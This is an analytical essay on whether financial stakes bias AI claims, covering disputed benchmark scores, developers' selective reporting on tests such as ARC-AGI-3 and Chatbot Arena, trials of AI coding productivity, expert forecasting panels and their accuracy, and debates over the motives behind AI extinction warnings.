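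The benchmark also had errors in 42% of its problems, which Epoch AI addressed in a new version released in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. An independent score is a better guide than a developer's only when the test is sound. Outside testers can have financial stakes too. Epoch AI has taken money from OpenAI, and in October 2026 it received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that also supports AI safety groups, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

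### Two scores for one model

A newer dispute is easier to resolve because ARC Prize, the outside tester, ran both versions of the test. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize confirmed that score, but only with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving a model's reasoning between moves. With the standard harness used for every company's model, Astra's best score was 62.7%.

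OpenAI had argued for the first kind of harness about five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but it's a good one, because the standard harness lacks settings that ChatGPT uses and so understates what customers get. Rivals' models also gain from better harnesses. One built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

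Astra's 99.9% score measures what it can do with its maker's software, while its 62.7% score on the standard harness is better for comparing companies. Many outlets misleadingly compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. TNW acknowledged that it had published the mismatched comparison.

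Other scores in the same launch changed after OpenAI published them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's reported rate of invented answers fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. OpenAI's reported FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some edits helped Anthropic, whose models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a health benchmark.

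OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points between runs and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. The edits mostly favoured OpenAI, but there were few of them and OpenAI reversed several, so they are weak evidence for either explanation. Anyone who collects developers' scores should save a dated copy of the page, because the developer may change the scores by the next day.

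### Choosing the best of many private tests

A developer can benefit from noise in test results by testing many versions of a model and choosing which result the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), argued that developers had done this on Chatbot Arena, a website that publicly ranks models using votes from people who compare two anonymous answers. The researchers found that a few large companies could test several versions privately before a launch, and that Meta had tested 27 in the months before it released Llama 4.

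Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores would on average be about two standard deviations, or 20 points, above the true value. A company that tested only one version would get no such boost.

Chatbot Arena's operator replied that its testing policy was public, that any developer could submit several versions, and that it published scores only for models that developers released. The last point answers part of the criticism, since a company can't simply advertise its highest private score. But the chosen version's private score may be high partly by luck, and the published score removes that luck only if it uses votes cast after the company made its choice. Even then, a company that tests 27 versions may find one that voters really do prefer. Its higher score would be accurate, although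 pleasing voters isn't the same as being more capable.

Both sides had a stake, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which sells models that compete with Meta's, and the operator depended on large developers to supply popular models. The paper's evidence about private testing doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because others could look for the same anonymous models in the voting data.

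Meta denied reports that it had raised Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version of the model instead of the public one. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. An admission like that is better evidence than any gap between two scores, but researchers can't count on getting one.

### Whether AI speeds up programmers

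Buyers care more about whether a tool saves time than about test scores. In one of the best-known early trials, researchers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and MIT tested the coding assistant that GitHub sells (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*). They asked 95 programmers to build a simple web server and gave a random half access to the assistant. Those with access finished in 56% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%.

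METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result two years later. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from projects they already knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI, and those tasks took 19% longer than the others (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

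The gap between these trials is weak evidence that Microsoft's interest in selling the assistant shaped its result, because the trials used different tasks, tools and programmers. A small new program is close to ideal work for an AI tool, while an expert changing familiar code has less to gain. Microsoft's choice of an easy task may itself be a form of bias, like a drug company's choice to test its product against a weak competitor, but an academic with a small budget might have chosen the same task.

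Cui, Demirer and colleagues, again including Microsoft researchers, later ran trials with nearly 5,000 programmers doing their normal jobs at three companies. Those with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks. This benefit is smaller than the web-server trial suggested, even though the seller was still involved, so the kind of work must explain a good part of the difference.

The METR programmers had no assistant to sell, yet they misjudged their own results by about 39 percentage points in AI's favour. Satisfied customers who give testimonials can likewise badly overestimate the time they saved, even with no financial stake.

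METR's 2026 follow-up no longer supported a slowdown. Among programmers returning from the first trial, tasks with AI took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, tasks with AI took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. As AI became more useful, the trial was more likely to miss the tasks on which it would have helped most. The 2025 result describes tools from early 2025, so anyone who cites it to dismiss the capability of current tools is relying on outdated evidence.

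### Apple's paper on the limits of reasoning

Developers can also gain from dismissing a capability, especially when rivals have more of it. In June 2025, Apple was widely seen as behind in AI and had recently postponed an improved version of its assistant, Siri. That month its researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), about models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They gave the models four kinds of puzzle and made each gradually harder. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain difficulty, and as the models neared that point, they wrote less reasoning instead of more. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits.

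Critics soon found flaws in the tests. In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three had no solution. The researchers had still marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

Lawsen also objected to the scoring of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. If each move takes about 10 tokens (the pieces of text that models produce), the 15-disc list needs about 328,000 tokens, roughly five times the researchers' limit of 64,000. Lawsen reported that models could instead write a short program that solved the puzzle.

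The limit can't explain every failure, because models began to fail at about eight discs, where the solution takes only 255 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated Apple's experiments for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models still struggled at around eight discs, as Apple had found. Apple's river-crossing result did not hold up, because the models easily solved crossings with more than 100 pairs once the puzzles were possible.

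Apple's commercial position adds little to this explanation. The impossible puzzles and the cap on length account for the failures that critics overturned, and careless researchers anywhere could have made the same mistakes. A financial stake might help explain why nobody caught them before publication, or why the title is so broad for a study of four puzzles. But members of the same group had published a similarly sceptical paper about mathematical reasoning in October 2024, before the Siri delay, so they may already have held that view. One paper can't show whether the stake mattered. A researcher would need to compare many Apple papers with papers on the same question by people outside the industry, and check whether errors in Apple's work more often made rivals' models look bad.

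Later results have weakened the broad conclusion. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, and Astra scored nearly 98% on FrontierMath's hardest problems. The puzzle failures were partly real, but they came from early-2025 models working without tools.

### Claims that need no trust

In mathematics, a developer can sometimes supply evidence that readers can verify without trusting anyone's account of the test. A mathematician or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. The check gives the same answer whoever runs it, so readers don't need to consider the author's shares or salary when judging whether the theorem is true.

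On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. That error was found quickly, but experts may need months to read a conventional proof, while a program can check a formal one almost at once.

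Even after a proof checker accepts a proof, a reader has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because the checker would also accept a correct proof of an easier theorem. A correct proof also doesn't show how often the model succeeds, how much computing power it used or how much help it had. OpenAI's model had worked on about 4,000 problems and produced solutions or progress on 372, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Someone who saw only the successes would not know that the model had made no reported progress on roughly nine problems out of ten.

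A benchmark can prevent a developer from choosing the problems, softening their wording or spending without limit. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems, chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, that were still open in August 2026. For each one, a model must prove or disprove a formal statement in Lean within a fixed budget. No equivalent test exists for the claim that a model can do a junior accountant's job, because people first have to agree on what would count as doing it.

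## Comparing the forecasts of people with and without a stake

Because forecasts can't be rerun like benchmarks, researchers need other ways to test whether financial interests bias forecasts about AI. They can ask people with and without a stake the same question and compare their answers. They can also wait for the outcome and check whether people with a stake tend to err in the direction that would have benefited them.

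A difference in forecasts cannot by itself show who is biased. Suppose AI company staff give a 40% chance that AI will pass some test by 2028, and professors give 20%. The staff may be exaggerating, or they may know about unreleased models. The professors may be too dismissive of a technology that competes with their own expertise. Learning the outcome doesn't change the size of the gap, because the outcome cancels:

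(staff forecast − outcome) − (professors' forecast − outcome) = staff forecast − professors' forecast

But the outcomes of many such questions show which group is closer. If such events happen 20% of the time, the staff's forecasts are too high, and if they happen 40% of the time, the professors' are too low. Identical forecasts don't rule out bias either, since both groups could be wrong by the same amount.

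### A panel of 339 experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison so far. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and surveys the panel's members about once a month. The first three surveys include answers from 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveyed 60 "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

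Most questions came with written rules for deciding the answer. The institute pays experts $2,000 a year if they complete every survey and awards prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

Murphy and colleagues identified 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant faster AI progress. They compared every pair of expert groups on each forecast, and 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. They concluded that the groups largely expected similar futures, contrary to the popular belief that company staff are optimists and economists are sceptics.

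Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results at the usual 5% threshold. Twelve more than that would be surprising if the comparisons were independent, but the same people answered many of the questions, and some of the forecasts are low, middle and high estimates of a single quantity. Only 204 of the comparisons involved industry staff. The others, such as those between economists and policy researchers, provide little evidence about the influence of financial interests.

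The panel could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups. On one question about mathematics, the middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 30% to 81%, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 37 points. With 76 people in each group, a simple test would detect a true gap of 17 points about four times in five, but a gap of 8 points only about one time in four.

The four groups are also only a rough guide to who had a financial stake. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If only those 20 had inflated a forecast, by 20 points each, the industry average would have risen by about 5 points. Some of the computer scientists probably had company grants, which would further shrink the gap between them and the industry experts, as hidden stakes did in the earlier example of 200 speakers.

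People who agree to take part may differ from those who decline. Staff of the top AI developers made up 18% of the people the institute set out to represent but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk, made up 14% of the people it set out to represent but 28% of those who answered. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, the main results barely changed. But weighting can't correct the results if the company staff who took part think differently from their colleagues who refused.

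### How far company leaders differed from the panel

The heads of AI companies predicted much faster progress than the panel did. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would probably arrive before January 2029. Elon Musk of xAI was almost certain that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and predicted AGI in five to ten years.

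Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030. These statements describe very different economies, though they aren't direct opposites, because white-collar jobs can grow while unemployment rises.

The panel's best-known result on this point had to be corrected. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress, in which AI surpasses the best human minds. The paper first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

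A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to that wording in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario and someone who is 99% sure of it should both answer "30%", so their answers don't reveal how likely they think any scenario is. Similarly, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. The institute changed the wording in December 2025.

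The critic also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, which may have led respondents to treat large advances as the minimum. One of the paper's authors replied that "best match" also covered slower progress than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level. The criticism of the wording is reasonable, but the comparison between expert groups doesn't depend on these scenarios because most of the panel's questions didn't use them.

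Company leaders have the largest financial stakes in this debate, but they also see unreleased models, and many started their companies because they already expected AI to transform the world. Journalists are also more likely to quote a bold prediction than a dull one. Ordinary staff share some of the leaders' information and financial interest, yet the industry group's forecasts were much like those of the other groups. That could mean the leaders' bold forecasts come from their role as their companies' chief salesmen, or from the kind of person who founds such a company. The panel had too few staff from the leading companies to tell.

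### Economists and AI company employees

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared the forecasts of academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The employees came from organisations that build frontier models, so they had a more direct stake than people in the panel's broad industry category.

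The median person in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts. Forecasts varied much more within groups than between them, so knowing that someone works for an AI company would help little in guessing their forecast.

The survey also asked what would happen to the economy if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid. This helps in studying financial stakes, because an employee could exaggerate either the speed of AI progress or its effect on the economy. When two people answer for the same scenario, their answers can't differ because one of them has seen a more capable model. Economists expected growth of 3.5% in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because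 they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

The two studies are not fully independent, since Karger, Murphy, Rosenberg and several others worked on both. Both papers disclose funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A funder of AI safety work might welcome forecasts of rapid progress, because they make that work look urgent. The panel's main finding was that experts expected slower progress than company leaders did, so there is no obvious sign of bias in the funder's favour.

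### The Brier score and signed error

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance has an expected score of 0.24 if they report 60%. If they report 90% to attract attention, their expected score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse.

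Squaring removes the direction of the error, so a study of bias also needs the signed error:

signed error = forecast − outcome

Suppose seven of ten predicted AI advances happen. A forecaster who gave each one a 90% chance and a forecaster who gave each one a 50% chance both have an average Brier score of 0.25, although the first was too optimistic and the second too pessimistic. Their average signed errors (forecast probability minus outcome) show this difference, at +0.20 for the optimist and −0.20 for the pessimist. An author whose book attacks AI would profit from a negative error, which means underestimating the chance of advances.

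Detecting a systematic error in a group's forecasts requires many events with known outcomes. If a group assigns an average probability of 60% to events that happen half the time, its forecasts are on average 10 percentage points too high. A researcher would need nearly 100 independent events before expecting the 95% confidence interval around that average error to exclude zero.

### A Millennium Prize problem falls

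In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Only one had been solved when the panel considered whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

It happened within about a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented a proof by one of its unreleased systems that the equations describing fluid flow can break down, along with a version that a computer could check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result "massive" but noted that it was controversial. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution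 of prime numbers. Euronews covered the announcement under the headline *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

| Forecast for 2040 | Brier score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (a quarter of experts went higher) | 0.04 | −0.19 |
| 60% (the median) | 0.16 | −0.40 |
| 30% (a quarter of experts went lower) | 0.49 | −0.70 |

When an event happens, every forecast below 100% has a negative signed error, so the minus signs alone don't show that experts were too pessimistic. Someone who says 30% expects such events to happen three times in ten, and this may have been one of the three. If a reader initially thought 81% and 30% were equally likely to be the right probability, the event would favour 81% by 0.81 to 0.30, or 2.7 to 1, which is useful evidence but far from conclusive.

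Questions that settle early also give a misleading sample. The answer to "Will this happen by 2040?" can become yes in 2026, but it can't become no until 2040. Suppose a forecaster gives ten such events a 50% chance each, and exactly five will happen. If one happens in 2026 and a researcher scores it right away, the forecaster appears to have been 50 points too low. A fair comparison requires scoring all the questions together after their shared deadline.

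Under the panel's rules, the question resolves as yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports a solution found by AI or with substantial help from it. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, recognises that the Riemann proof has passed formal verification but says that people still need to understand it. Some experts who gave low forecasts had pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. The median forecast of 10% for the end of 2027 will earn an excellent score of 0.01 if the institute has reported no solution by then, and a score of 0.81 if it has. Researchers should therefore record when the event happened as well as how the question resolved.

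The experts' written reasons reveal more about stakes than the scores do. Many who gave high forecasts cited Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that DeepMind was "close to solving" one of the problems and expected the result within a year to 18 months. One expert who gave a low forecast dismissed such predictions as coming from "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". Hassabis did have a vested interest, but only about two months after his deadline, OpenAI published a solution to the problem DeepMind was reportedly working on. In this case, an expert who ignored the claim because of who made it would have missed useful information.

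Insiders can be too pessimistic as well. OpenAI had its model attempt all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Brown said this after the success, when expressing surprise made the result seem more impressive, so the remark is much weaker evidence than a probability written down beforehand.

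### Other signs that the panel was too cautious

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the panel's fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. Panelists forecast the best score any AI model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore at least 19 percentage points too low, and AI reached the 2030 forecast about five years early.

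A reader pointed out that this section of the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The top four earlier models had solved one each. With so few problems, a model that would normally solve a fifth of them might well solve a third by luck. The question also asked about the highest score of any model, and when many models take the test, at least one is likely to get a lucky score. The panel did make an error, but its size exaggerates how far experts had misjudged AI's programming ability.

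In an earlier study by the institute, both experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress on three well-known benchmarks. Panel members expected the best score on FrontierMath's easier tiers to be 75% by 2030, but GPT-6 Astra has already scored higher than that on the hardest tier.

These errors seem more likely to come from most people extrapolating too cautiously from the AI they had used than from financial interests. Experts, superforecasters and the public have different financial interests but gave similar forecasts on the Millennium Prize question. We can't measure the effect of a stake from an error that everyone shared, but the error does mean that the average expert isn't a neutral standard for judging company leaders. Someone who agreed with the panel in 2025 would have greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

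### Scoring company leaders and sceptics

Company leaders seldom give probabilities, so their public predictions can usually be scored only as right or wrong. The table includes every prediction by a named person whose deadline had passed by December 2026 and that appears in Murphy and colleagues' paper or in the settled list of AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It also includes a sceptic's dated answer to one of these predictions.

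| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, then also at Google | AI makes radiologists obsolete | 2021 | Missed, too fast |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI is smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed, too fast |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Missed, too fast |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed, too fast |
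| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A Millennium Prize problem falls | Mid-2026 | Missed by about two months |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist and critic of the industry | AGI does not arrive | End of 2025 | Hit |

All five people with a stake in AI companies predicted faster progress than occurred, an error that suits their interests. But several of these verdicts are debatable. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, which he could have written even if he thought they probably wouldn't. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, and later said that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic. The verdicts would be less debatable if a researcher had settled these details when the predictions were made.

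AI Forecast Ledger also lists one hit, a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One hit in five settled predictions gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 62% for the underlying hit rate. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than average and so more likely to fail. Three of the misses also had the same deadline, so they largely reflect how far AI had advanced in a single year.

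Marcus's record is hard to compare with the leaders'. Predicting that nothing dramatic will happen within 12 months is usually safe, and someone who repeats it every year will be right until something dramatic happens. Other sceptics avoid misses by giving no date. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one 15 months later. The rule counts only dated predictions, so it excludes that statement and can make sceptics look more accurate than they were.

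The leaders' forecasts for general intelligence and AI's effects on work were too early, while the panel underestimated progress on mathematics and programming tests. Each group could be right about the part of the subject it knows best, or AI may have advanced faster on tests than in workplaces. Separating financial bias from a difference in subject matter would require the leaders to give probabilities on the panel's questions.

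### Forecasters who invest on their forecasts

The panel's accuracy prizes depend only on what happens, so they give forecasters an incentive to be right. But a company's shares also rise when other people believe a forecast, and a shareholder can sell before anyone knows whether it was correct.

Some forecasters acquire a financial stake because of what they predict. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was plausible, then started an investment fund with the same name. The fund can't explain the original forecast, because the forecast came first, but it could affect how he reacts to later evidence. A researcher could test for this by comparing changes in his forecasts since he started the fund with changes in the forecasts of people who agreed with him in 2024 but didn't invest. The same test would work for an investor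 who expects AI shares to fall, bets against them and then gives interviews about a bubble.

A forecaster who bets money on a prediction probably believes it, but can still be badly wrong. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A grades on five out of six of his exams before 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of them. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam.

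### The shift in November 2026

In November 2026 several forecasters outside the AI companies moved towards the leaders' view. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario "AI 2027", said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless the world deliberately slowed down. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'*. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel abandoned an earlier view that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

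Patel gave AI's rapid advance in mathematics as a major reason, and anyone can check much of that evidence. If people without shares in AI companies reach similar forecasts from public evidence, then some of the leaders' earlier boldness may have come from seeing that evidence sooner. But these forecasters read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters. People outside the AI companies can also have a stake, since dramatic forecasts can attract donors and listeners.

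Not everyone with a stake in fast progress moved the same way. Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

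## Testing whether warnings and dismissals follow the money

Researchers can't score a warning that AI may cause human extinction the way they can eventually score a forecast about a mathematics prize. If the warning came true, nobody would be left to score it, and another year of survival is little evidence against it because almost everyone expected that anyway. To test whether money shapes such statements, researchers have to check what the people making them said before they had a financial stake and after they gave it up.

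### Three theories about motives

One theory is that extinction warnings help sell AI. Its best defence comes from Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, points out that AI companies spend enormous sums on a business that hasn't yet proved itself, so they need investors to believe that AI is the most powerful technology in history. Warnings that it could end civilisation support that belief, and customers may conclude that it can also handle everyday tasks such as email. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying. The danger may be real, and talking about it may still help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

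A related charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Companies can face lawsuits and protests this year for copying authors' work or using up a town's water, while a disaster in 2035 costs them nothing today.

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. Safety audits and lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. A large developer could dislike the rules and still gain from them, because they would drive out its smaller rivals.

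The theory that dismissals follow the money comes from the history of tobacco. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that companies used in disputes over smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The companies promoted research that cast doubt on the danger, then cited the doubt as a reason to wait. To show the similarity to the AI debate, Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess the subject of each. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about an AI bill. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but people who object to a false alarm also ask for more evidence, so we can't tell from the resemblance whether the alarm about AI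 is false.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls the theories about warnings "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be a very bad strategy. Alexander is connected to the dispute because he co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former employees he cites.

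Since at least 2024, defenders of the AI companies' sincerity have made the simpler point that most leaders of large technology companies play down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that the arrival of AGI didn't worry him at all. All three companies sell AI, so if warnings helped sales, their leaders would have had reason to issue them too.

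| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings sell AI | People with a stake warn more than people without one, and investors pay more after hearing them | Companies tone the warnings down for investors |
| Warnings shut out rivals | Developers that warn of danger support rules that hurt small companies most | They oppose new rules, or support rules that mainly burden themselves |
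| Dismissals protect revenue | People who would lose money from regulation dismiss risk more often than others | People with nothing to lose dismiss it just as often |

### Are insiders more alarmed than outsiders?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey asked them to imagine AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100% among five possible outcomes for humanity. The median respondents in industry and academia both gave a 5% chance to the worst outcome, described as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents in industry gave the best outcome a slightly higher chance, 12.75% against 10% in academia.

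The sales theory predicts more alarm in industry and the tobacco theory predicts less, so equal medians fit neither well. But medians are a coarse measure here, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 45% of people in industry and 30% in academia had answered below 5%, both medians could still have been exactly 5%. As in the panel of 339 experts, probably few of the people in industry worked for the handful of developers that issue warnings. Industry staff were also only 61% as common among the people who replied as among those who didn't.

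A more basic problem is that the survey measured private belief. Respondents had no commercial motive when answering AI Impacts, which published their answers without names. Serazio's argument concerns what companies choose to emphasise in public, which can differ greatly even between groups with the same beliefs.

Some critics suspect that the survey attracted people who already worried about AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of such AI also gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. This is a good answer to the claim that activists produced the result. The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both support work on AI safety. AI Impacts says that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of it is used to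 pay respondents, which makes the sample less biased. This helps to defend the answers, but a different funder might have paid for different questions.

One comparison in the paper probably contains an error. Among people who had thought a lot about the subject, 71% reportedly gave the worst outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. If correct, these figures would suggest that alarm is linked more to attention than to money. But they would also mean that these two groups made up about 1,000 of the roughly 1,030 respondents who gave 10% or more, leaving almost nobody from the 970 or so who had thought about it a moderate amount.

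AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 with 1,580 researchers, whom Alexander describes as mostly academics without company affiliations. He reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Alarm is therefore common outside the companies, but he gives no matching figure for people inside them, so we can't tell whether the two groups are equally worried. Academics can also have a financial stake, as the study of professors at four universities showed.

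Interviews suggest that the leading companies do differ from universities. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an employee at one of these companies said its leaders raised their worries unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers even thought about the problem. The interviewers attribute the divide to culture, commercial incentives and closeness to the newest systems, all of which differ between the two groups. Their sample is far smaller than those of the surveys, but it includes employees of the leading companies, whom the surveys' broad "industry" category mostly misses.

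### What founders said before they had companies

In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei took part in a debate about the danger of superintelligence that fills 62 pages. Alexander says Amodei didn't work in technology at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. His Anthropic shares can't have caused beliefs he held years before the company existed.

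This is strong evidence against the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude, but weak evidence about the current volume of his warnings. A person who thinks AI could destroy humanity must also think it could be extraordinarily powerful, which is a good reason to found an AI company. Investors may then back the founders who describe that power most vividly, in which case they would be selecting for such claims rather than influencing them.

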